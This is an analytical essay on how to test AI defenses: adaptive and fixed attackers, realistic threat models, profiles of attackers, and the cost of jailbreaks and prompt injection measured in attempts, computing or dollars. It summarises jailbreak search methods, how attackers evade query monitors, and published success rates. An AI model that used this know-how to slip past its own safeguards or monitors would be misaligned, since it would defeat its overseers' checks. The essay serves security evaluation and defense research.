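| Bayoumi and colleagues, layered defense on Qwen | Only what replies reveal | up to 10 | 9.7% | 45.0% |

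The rows differ in model and goal as well as in attacker, so they don't show how much each extra piece of knowledge helps the attacker.

SnapGuard is the most extreme case in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark and isn't typical. Across all 11 defenses for browser agents, the average attack success rate rose from about 81% with the fixed pages to 92% with the adapted ones. Most of the defenses had already failed against the fixed attack, whose pop-ups looked like ordinary sign-in or security notices, so using an adaptive attacker hardly changed the verdict on them.

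Bayoumi and colleagues checked how much of their attacker's success came from adapting. They repeated the attack on 100 harmful requests while hiding the replies, so the attacker learned only that each attempt had failed. Against the layered defense, the fixed prompts succeeded on 11 requests, the attacker without replies on 41, and the attacker with replies on 48. Without any defense, the figures were 33, 70 and 72. On this model, most of the improvement came from having ten tries instead of one. The differences between reading and not reading the replies were small enough to be due to chance.

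Developers of new defenses don't agree on what to assume about attackers either. Zhang and colleagues describe three recent defenses for web agents. WARD was trained to withstand attackers who adapt their text, WebAgentGuard was tested against a single fixed instruction aimed at the guard, and DeAction's developers didn't consider attacks tailored to it.

Zhang and colleagues' test of their own defense shows how easily researchers can overlook an attacker's ability to adapt. They retrained WARD on their attack pages and cut successful attacks on browser agents from 87.0% to zero. But 87.0% is the success rate of the fixed pages, so it appears that no attacker had the chance to adapt to the retrained version. That version also raised false alarms on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups, up from 1.1%.

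### Whether this attacker is too strong

Critics reply that this view grants the attacker knowledge and resources that real attackers have to work for. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) points out that someone who knows everything about a defense may already control the defender's systems, and so have no need to fool a classifier. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) develop the objection at length in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, arguing that reviewers accept attacks with generous assumptions but expect defenses to be nearly perfect, and that this has held back useful work on defenses.

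Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a published attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who somehow has full access to the detection model and knows all or part of the access log. The log averaged about 82,500 entries a week. Even the attacker with partial knowledge had to know 30% of them, or about 24,700, but Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but could probably bypass the detector.

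They also object that researchers usually test a model alone, while real operators can watch for suspicious activity and respond. They attacked an image classifier 100 times with the usual limit of 8/255, and every attack succeeded. They then added a monitor that raised an alarm when a query closely resembled one of the last 50 queries. With the monitor in place, an attacker with full access to the model succeeded 7 times in 100, and one who saw only its outputs succeeded 13 times. The monitor raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary images and voice commands.

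But the same experiment also supports assuming that the attacker knows the defense. When the attacker suspected a monitor and correctly guessed how far back its memory went, the attack succeeded almost every time. Eykholt and colleagues answer that guessing takes extra queries and that a wrong guess alerts the operator. An attacker who has the model's weights can avoid the monitor completely by preparing the attack on a private copy. An attacker can also avoid it by using ordinary-looking queries to train an imitation of the model, which Eykholt and colleagues mention but don't address.

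Eykholt and colleagues have weaker evidence that strict standards have held back good defenses. At two major security conferences in 2023, they counted 21 papers on this kind of attack and 4 on defenses. They also describe a rejected paper whose authors had tested adaptively, asked a reviewer how to do better and received no answer. The count doesn't show that any of the missing defenses would have worked, and Eykholt and colleagues don't claim that the defenses in the rejected papers would have. All 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed peer review, which suggests that reviewers were often too lenient.

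The two sides partly agree. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an operator can still monitor queries or ban accounts, and a tester can include those measures while assuming that the attacker knows about them. Nasr and colleagues likewise accept that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers as part of a larger defense. The two sides still disagree about whether every system needs to withstand the strong attacker. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that many threats are too unlikely, or too easy to handle by other means, to justify building a robust model. Surveys of actual attacks give that argument some support.

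### Whether a test that everything fails can rank defenses

A buyer who must choose between two imperfect defenses learns little from hearing that both are broken. Some supporters of testing against strong attackers acknowledge a version of this problem. Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr, write that defenses are harder to compare for language models than for image classifiers because attackers may type anything. They recommend that researchers who want to advance scientific understanding work on narrower, formally defined problems.

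Strong attacks have not defeated all defenses equally. In 2018, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy while other defenses dropped to zero. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack scored 0% against every defense and against the undefended model, so it could not distinguish between the defenses. The search attack did, scoring 47% against Spotlighting and 75% against PromptGuard, which was no better than having no defense.

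Bayoumi and colleagues found the same pattern on another model, Llama 3.1 8B. Against fixed prompts, Spotlighting and a defense that reminds the model of its safety obligations performed about equally well, with attacks succeeding 7.0% and 8.0% of the time. With ten tries, the attacker beat Spotlighting on 31.3% of requests and the reminder on 16.3%. A buyer relying on the fixed test could easily have picked Spotlighting, which the attacker beat nearly twice as often. The comparison also took little computing, about 165 hours on a single consumer graphics card for all eight adaptive tests.

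Such rankings are only fair if the tester tries equally hard against each defense. Bayoumi and colleagues could compare defenses because they gave the same attacker ten tries against each one. Nasr and colleagues chose attacks and benchmarks to suit each defense, and they warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable. Tailoring the attack makes a tester more likely to find a particular defense's weakness, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the next defense scored better because it was stronger or because the tester had fewer good ideas for attacking it.

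## The view that the attacker should be the one expected in practice

A defense has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. It may raise false alarms, as the retrained browser guard WARD did, or mislabel ordinary photographs more often, as heavily smoothed image classifiers do. People who favor realistic threat models argue that a company should accept these drawbacks only to stop attackers it has reason to expect. The money it spends on resisting a highly skilled attacker who never comes can't go toward fixing the weak passwords and unpatched software that ordinary criminals look for.

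Even attackers who use AI mostly exploit familiar weaknesses. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI has made attackers faster and more persistent and lowered their costs, but that none of the weaknesses they were exploiting was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

### The cheapest attack that works

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the real situations that researchers had used to justify the rule that an attacker may change an image only imperceptibly. They found none that convincingly required the rule. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over instead of computing a pattern that passers-by won't notice.

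They proposed starting from what the attacker needs. A pirate streaming a film has to keep it watchable but can add a border or change the colors. A spammer can send any message that still sells the product. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything, because nobody else is looking. All three have more freedom than the 8/255 rule allows, so a realistic attacker isn't always weaker.

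*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector and found simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. Following a gradient takes expertise and either the model itself or a way to approximate it, so an attacker who can succeed with an image editor has no reason to bother. This is good evidence about the detector as it stood, but weaker evidence about what attackers would do if the developers fixed the problem with logos, because the next easiest attack might be a technical one.

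### How much access companies give outsiders

Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), they compared what respondents said an outsider could see or interact with to what published attacks require.

Only 4.1% of respondents described a system open to white-box evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to get a wrong answer. When Grosse and colleagues dropped the requirement to see the model, the share rose to 34.6%. They also compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that 11 published black-box attacks need:

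| Queries an outsider can make | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | |

The remaining 19.1% didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a range that companies rarely use, and that threat models in research tend to be too generous to the attacker. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher, so the typical published attack is feasible against about 24% of respondents' systems (the sum of the bottom three rows), though impossible against most.

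Research also overestimated how much training data an attacker could usually poison. Of 16 papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, 13 assumed an attacker who could alter 10% to 30% of the data, while at most 10.7% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. But 48.1% of respondents started with somebody else's model and trained it further, and an attacker who had tampered with that model wouldn't need to alter the company's data.

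The survey covers the access companies intended to give, and Grosse and colleagues note that the real exposure may be larger. They also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about chatbots, which typically let anyone with an account send many messages. Even a tight limit on messages might not help much there, since Nasr and colleagues' successful searches typically took about a hundred queries or fewer.

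### When robustness pays for itself

Raff and colleagues turned the argument about cost into a formula. Suppose an ordinary model is right on a share A of normal inputs and falls for every attack. A robust model loses z in accuracy but does equally well on normal inputs and attacks. If attacks make up a share p of all inputs, and every error costs the same, the robust model is worth having only when

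z < A × p

With A = 95% and p = 1%, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. This calculation leaves out training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily take 100 times as much computing for a robust model.

Errors rarely cost the same, though. A bank can often recover a loan it made by mistake, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives

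z < k × p × A ÷ (1 − p + k × p)

With k = 10, the robust model needs to be only about 86.3% accurate.

Both formulas make the robust model look better than it is, because no image defense resists attacks as well as it handles normal inputs. Mądry and colleagues' model is 87.3% accurate on unaltered images and 45.8% accurate under attack. Compared with an ordinary model that is 95% accurate on unaltered images but always fooled by attacks, it would be the better choice only if at least about 14% of inputs were attacks. If each successful attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold would fall to 1.7%.

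The answer therefore depends on p and k, and companies seldom know either. Raff and colleagues rate black-box and gray-box evasion as realistic for an average company and white-box attacks as impractical, but they say these ratings are based on their own judgment. They also suggest measuring p by checking a random sample of predictions by hand. If a company checks 300 and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of inputs, provided its staff can recognize them.

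The formula also shows why expecting few attackers doesn't always justify a weak defense. Almost nobody who uses a chatbot wants to build a biological weapon, so p is tiny, but k is enormous.

Raff and colleagues make an exception for products that attackers can get a copy of and study. In one of their cases, outsiders studied the antivirus product Cylance and worked out what to add to malicious files so that it would classify them as safe. Anyone could buy the product, so a white-box attack was realistic, and Raff and colleagues considered a robust model one of the only viable remedies. Developers of open-weight models are in the same position because anyone can download their models.

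### Six attributes of an attacker

Companies that want to plan for a realistic attacker need a way to describe one. Some AI developers use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" in their safety policies, but testers have to guess what these mean. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes scoring attackers on six attributes. The last column below gives Zhang's scores for a small criminal group.

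| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing services | Redefines what is thought possible with AI | 3 of 5: builds tools around models |
| Domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery | 2 of 5: knows the concepts |
| Organization | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | 2 of 5: five people, informal leadership |
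| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities | 3 of 4: its own purpose-built systems |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 3 of 5: $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months | 2 of 5: one day to one week |

Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe cost less than $50,000, while the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. The time tiers draw on how long terrorists planned their attacks and how long hackers stayed in a network before anyone noticed. Zhang acknowledges that planning and hiding in a network are different phases of an attack and uses these times only as rough guides.

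Separate scores help because two attackers of similar overall strength can need different tests. Zhang contrasts the criminals with a radicalized graduate student in microbiology who has little money but several months to spare. The student already has the expertise, so a tester should find out whether a model helps with planning. The criminals know little about their targets, so the tester should find out whether the model gives them that knowledge.

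Assigning the scores still takes judgment. For instance, Zhang describes the criminals' infrastructure as rented but puts it in the tier for systems that an attacker owns and controls.

### From a profile to a test

Zhang asks whether a tester should allow a given attacker five attempts or 100, but doesn't offer a way to decide. A tester could make a rough estimate with a few more assumptions.

Suppose a company wants to know whether the criminal group could break into a network guarded by its AI monitoring system. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that in a UK government test on a simulated network, the quickest successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Suppose also that each of the five criminals works ten hours a day and keeps four AI agents running around the clock, that the monitor stops 99.5% of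 attempts (an attempt is one complete attack by an agent), and that attempts are independent of one another.

| | One day | One week |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of human work | 50 | 350 |
| Attempts, with 20 agents at a time | 80 | 620 |
| Cost of computing | $4,000 | $31,000 |
| Chance of at least one break-in | 33% | 96% |

Both columns fit the profile, yet the company would probably pass the shorter test and fail the longer one. The group is limited by the assumption that one person can manage only four agents. Money isn't the limit, since even the poorest version of the group, with $50,000, can pay for the full week. With $1 million and software to manage about 650 agents at once, the group could make 20,000 attempts in the same week.

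The $50 figure comes from the fastest run, so it is probably too low for a typical attempt. A real operator might also notice the early failures and lock the group out. A tester could account for both by using an average price and ending the test when the operator would have stepped in. The profile narrows the choice of test, but someone still has to decide how many agents to allow, and in this example that decision matters more than any of Zhang's six scores.

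### The attackers someone noticed

Profiles need evidence about real attackers, and most of it concerns attackers who were detected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they aren't typical. It also sees only how people use its own models, so a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private machine won't appear in its reports.

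Only one of the misuse cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. In that case, someone used a model's answers to train another model. The published cases don't show whether the safeguards on Fable and Mythos stopped or deterred other attackers, or whether some attackers got through unnoticed.

Some of the cases count against the idea that attackers in practice are unsophisticated. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, to rebuild the software until it went undetected. The group was adaptive in the strict sense, although it was evading conventional security products rather than an AI model's safeguards.

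In other cases, an attacker's resources were less closely tied to what they could do. One attacker, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion collective ShinyHunters, stole a victim's access to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A budget based on the attacker's own money would not have included that computing power. Another suspected member collected login tokens from more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. Zhang's scores for skill and organization may still describe the people accurately, but they are less useful for predicting what attack those people can mount.

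Public evidence of attacks also lags behind the attacks themselves. On November 3, 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that companies were finding far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The two statements measure different things, but a company that had used public evidence to set its threat model in October would have missed a change that had already begun.

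### How AI tools make a profile out of date

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how fast an attacker's tools can improve. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the UK institute built as its hardest test of whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack alone. It has stronger security controls than an earlier network, and its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed. A company that expected attackers to be only as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol would have treated this network as safe from a fully automated attack.

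The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what someone could do with the public versions. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The testing company Irregular tried GPT-6 Astra on other targets and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% for evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A well-defended company therefore has less reason to rewrite its attacker profile than one that relies on nobody bothering to attack it.

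The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) nevertheless warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The IT services firm fromIT reports in *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* that the agency considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. None of the advice that came with the warning was new, but the agency wanted organizations to follow it faster.

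### Revising the profile on a schedule

Defenders of realistic threat models answer that a profile can stay useful if someone revises it when it goes out of date. Zhang proposes that companies publish their profiles as standing policy, and that an outside auditor check every change to a profile and every new model's tests against it. The NCSC already revises its forecasts. In its first assessment of how AI would affect cyberattacks, it judged more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. A later assessment covered the period to 2027, and NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) extends to 2028.

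How often to revise the expected attacker depends on how fast attackers improve. The AI Security Institute measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in hours of expert human work, for a model to complete it with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

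| Time between revisions | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

On the newer estimate, a company that reviewed its attacker profile once a year would spend the last weeks before each review preparing for an attacker whose tools could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as real attackers' tools could. The AI Security Institute cautions that the trend is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that the models can do more than its results show because it limits the computing used per task.

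Some parts of a profile go out of date more slowly. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but is unlikely to fundamentally change their goals. A company could therefore keep its list of likely attackers for years while updating the number of attempts it allows them every few months.

A company can also prepare for future attackers by testing its defenses against today's best model with the safeguards off, because criminals may soon be able to run a similarly capable model themselves. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models trailed the best models by six to ten months, and the institute has since found a narrower gap. It warns, however, that the past gap doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

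Revising the attacker profile helps only if the defender can act on the change. The developer of a hosted chatbot can strengthen its safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall it, update the copies or see who is using them. The profile for an open-weight model therefore has to cover every attacker who might use it for as long as copies exist. If the time horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold in two years. Nobody has observed an attacker with tools like that, so the developer would have to assume one, much as researchers who favor strong attackers already do.

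## The view that testers should publish the cost of an attack

Some researchers want testers to measure how an attacker's chance of success grows as the attacker spends more, and to publish the whole curve. A bank worried about organized criminals could read the curve at a large budget, and a school worried about bored teenagers could read it at a small one. People who favor a mathematical bound, a strong attacker or a realistic one instead expect the tester to choose an attacker before testing begins.

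The idea comes from conventional security, where engineers rate a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. A tester who allows ten attempts and reports only the final result will give both the same score. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, not to stop every attack.

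### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 and 95% within 299. A developer can therefore truthfully report that 99% of attacks fail even if a patient attacker would probably break the system in an afternoon.

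Real attempts don't follow this formula for long. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often attackers succeeded against that older model in a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan:

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is nearly right at 10 attempts and badly wrong at 100. This is probably because some targets are much easier than others, and repeated attempts quickly use up the easy ones. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests, and the average chance of success is 1% per attempt. If every request has that same 1% chance, the attack will succeed on about 63 of them within 100 attempts each. But if ten requests have a 10% chance each and the other 90 have none, the average is still 1%, and the attack will never succeed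 on more than ten.

Attackers who learn from their failures shift the curve in the opposite direction, because their later attempts are better than their first. Readers therefore can't work out from a single success rate what happens after 100 attempts, so testers have to measure or estimate it.

### Estimating how many attempts an attacker needs

Measuring it can take thousands of attempts per request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out how to predict the result from a much smaller test. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After N attempts on each request, the share of requests still unbroken is approximately

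C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. Ten times as many attempts will divide the unbroken share by 10 if α = 1, but only by about 3 if α = 0.5, because a smaller α means that more of the requests are very hard to break.

Feng and colleagues use this to define Budget@τ, the number of attempts an attacker needs to succeed on a share τ of the requests. A tester makes n attempts on each request, records the share S that broke, estimates α from how unevenly the successes are spread, and calculates

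Budget@τ = n × ((1 − S) ÷ (1 − τ))^(1/α)

Suppose 100 attempts break 80% of requests, α is 0.5, and the tester wants to know the budget for 95%. The unbroken share has to fall from 20% to 5%, which is a factor of four. With α = 0.5 that takes 4² = 16 times as many attempts, or 1,600. With α = 1 it would take only 400. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows fastest when α is small, but their formulas imply the opposite.)

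The researchers checked the method by making 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, for every combination of three attacks and two models. In the three cases they published, they used 200 attempts per request to predict how many would be needed for 95% success. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. They also predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts from only 100, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Applying the independent formula to each request separately gave an average error of 12.0 points, largely because it gives no chance of success to any request that failed in all of the first 100 attempts.

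The curves also showed that the most dangerous attack depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, the fitted curves put the success rate at about 27% for an AI model trained to write jailbreaks and about 15% for random misspellings and capital letters. The random changes had overtaken the trained model by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the model.

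Feng and colleagues tested only two models, both now old, and the beta distribution fitted poorly in three of their 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The basic method also assumes that every request will break eventually. If 10% of requests can't be broken, the success rate will level off at 90%, and no budget will reach 95%. Feng and colleagues offer a version that allows for this, but a short test can hardly distinguish a request that never breaks from one that breaks once in 10,000 attempts.

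### Prompt injection by number of attempts

The two formulas give very different results for Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 48 to reach a 90% success rate. Fitting Feng and colleagues' formula to Gray Swan's results at 10 and 100 attempts gives α ≈ 0.25, which raises the number needed to about 17,000. Two points are too few to show that the formula fits, so 17,000 is only a rough guess, but the gap shows why a developer should publish more than the first-attempt rate.

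The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made a similar point in January 2025. It attacked an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Anthropic now publishes some results by number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With Anthropic's additional safeguards, the figure at 200 attempts was 57.1%.

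Newer models resist attacks better. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark, and the 2.0% rate it reported for Opus 5 is also low. But the Opus 5 rate covers only 15 attempts, which is few for an automated attacker, so it is weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed within 200.

OpenAI's published figures are harder to use. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, and instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. If the chance was 3.77% in every scenario, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. If the attack always worked in a few scenarios and never in the rest, 100 attempts would still succeed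 only 3.77% of the time. The average fits either case, so nobody can compare it with Anthropic's results at 100 or 200 attempts.

### What to count as the cost

Attempts vary in how much computing they take. Some attacks paste a request into a ready-made template, while others run a model hundreds of times to write one prompt. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count the arithmetic operations an attack requires, including those for the target model, any model that helps the attacker and the model that grades the answers. They plot the success rate against this total to find how much computing it takes to reach 50%.

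They compared two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, one about 15 times the size of the other. Breaking the larger model took 20 times as much computing as breaking the smaller one with a gradient-based attack, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. Making the model larger did little to stop the template attack, which after ten queries had succeeded on 99% of requests to the small model and 94% of requests to the large one. The gradient-based attack had succeeded on 99% and 73%.

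But much of the 20-fold increase comes from the model's size rather than its resistance. Each step of a gradient attack runs the target model many times, and a model 15 times the size needs about 15 times the computing per run, so the attacker needed only slightly more steps. An attacker using a hosted chatbot would pay the developer's price per message, or nothing on a free account, instead of paying for that computing directly.

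He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, object that outsiders can't know how much computing a closed model uses. They count messages sent to the target instead, partly because each one gives the developer another chance to notice the attacker. When they compared 11 attacks using the same number of messages, the ranking depended on that number. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a tree search had a higher success rate than random changes after five messages (60.5% to 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% to 96.0%). Across five models, a set of eight fixed templates succeeded 90.7% of the time on average, compared with 70.3% for the tree search with up to 100 messages.

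Counting messages also lets a tester account for the developer's response. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of success, and each failure carries a 5% chance that the developer bans the account. The attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before the account is banned, however many messages they're willing to send. A success therefore takes about six accounts on average, and the relevant cost is the price of those accounts.

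Combining an attack's success rate and number of steps into one score hides how success changes with effort, which a curve would show. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that counts a first-try success in full and deducts more for slower ones, up to 20% for a success that uses every allowed step. An attack that succeeds on 90% of requests but always needs the last step would score 72%, the same as one that succeeds on the first try on 72% of requests and fails on the rest. The researchers chose the 20% themselves, and a reader who sees only the score can't recover the success rate from it.

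### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

An attack's cost is easier to compare with an attacker's budget when it is given in dollars. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, published prices for breaking four leading models. To work out these prices, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced tester had put together.

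The attacker sought help with 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). Trying every combination on every goal would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds. A combination had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 goals in a domain to enter the second round, and on at least 12 of 24 new ones to enter the third. The researchers counted it as a universal jailbreak if it then succeeded on at least 75% of the domain's 72 goals.

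| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The published prices therefore apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software but doesn't know which techniques work.

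The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result. It says $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". But the technical report counts a jailbreak if it is universal in just one domain, and none was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $58 is also an average, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, but has to spend money confirming that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues separately modeled such an attacker, who drops any combination that fails a quick check on eight goals and tests the others about 100 times. Their calculation also raises the price when the successful combinations are near-copies of one another. For cyber threats, this attacker would pay about $206 to break Grok 4.5, and one who skipped the quick check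 would pay $954. The simple average from the same test results was $24, so the highest estimate is about 40 times the lowest.

Timm and colleagues also varied the other assumptions and the order of the models didn't change, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the prices.

### What finding no jailbreak is worth

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI reports that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost more than about $14,200. The estimate uses a standard statistical rule. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, 1,000 random picks would miss them all about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% work and that a random search would take more than 333 tries on average. Multiplying that number of tries by the cost of testing each combination gives the minimum cost.

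This minimum depends heavily on how long FAR.AI searched. If the researchers had tried twice as many combinations and all had failed, their formula would have given about twice the price, although the models would be no stronger. The minimum is the same $14,200 for both models in every domain, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so it can't show which model is hardest to break. It is also a minimum only for the average cost of a random search, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. The calculation doesn't cover an attacker with a technique outside the 67.

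FAR.AI's automated graders probably also missed some jailbreaks. When people checked 600 replies, they found 246 real successes, of which the graders had missed 58, or 23.6%. If the graders miss successes at that rate everywhere, a jailbreak that works on 90% of goals will score about 69% and fall short of the 75% threshold. In biology they missed a third, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since the researchers found ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence that none exist than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed only 11.4% of successes. False alarms were rare, at 2.3%, so the jailbreaks FAR.AI counted are probably real.

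FAR.AI excluded attacks that repeatedly query the target and adjust to its replies, its biggest omission, because running them on so many goals would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Adaptive attacks have already beaten versions of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for screening conversations. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to break, but much weaker evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were hard to break. The Fable 5 result also describes an older model, which Anthropic has since replaced, most recently with the version described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

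### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how much expert time an attack takes. In December 2025 it reported that its testers needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. At $100 an hour, the cost of the expert's time rose from about $17 to over $700. Time is a natural measure for attacks that depend on human ingenuity, which FAR.AI's random search leaves out.

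Hours of attack effort are only comparable if the attackers have similar skill and experience. A specialist may need seven hours to break safeguards that a novice would never break, and only one hour if they have already broken a similar model. The 1,000 hours spent in Anthropic's unsuccessful bug bounty are not directly comparable with seven hours, because many people shared them and the targets were cybersecurity safeguards, not biological ones. A thousand people who each spend an hour trying obvious ideas will learn less about a system than one person who works on it for six months.

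### The choices a curve leaves open

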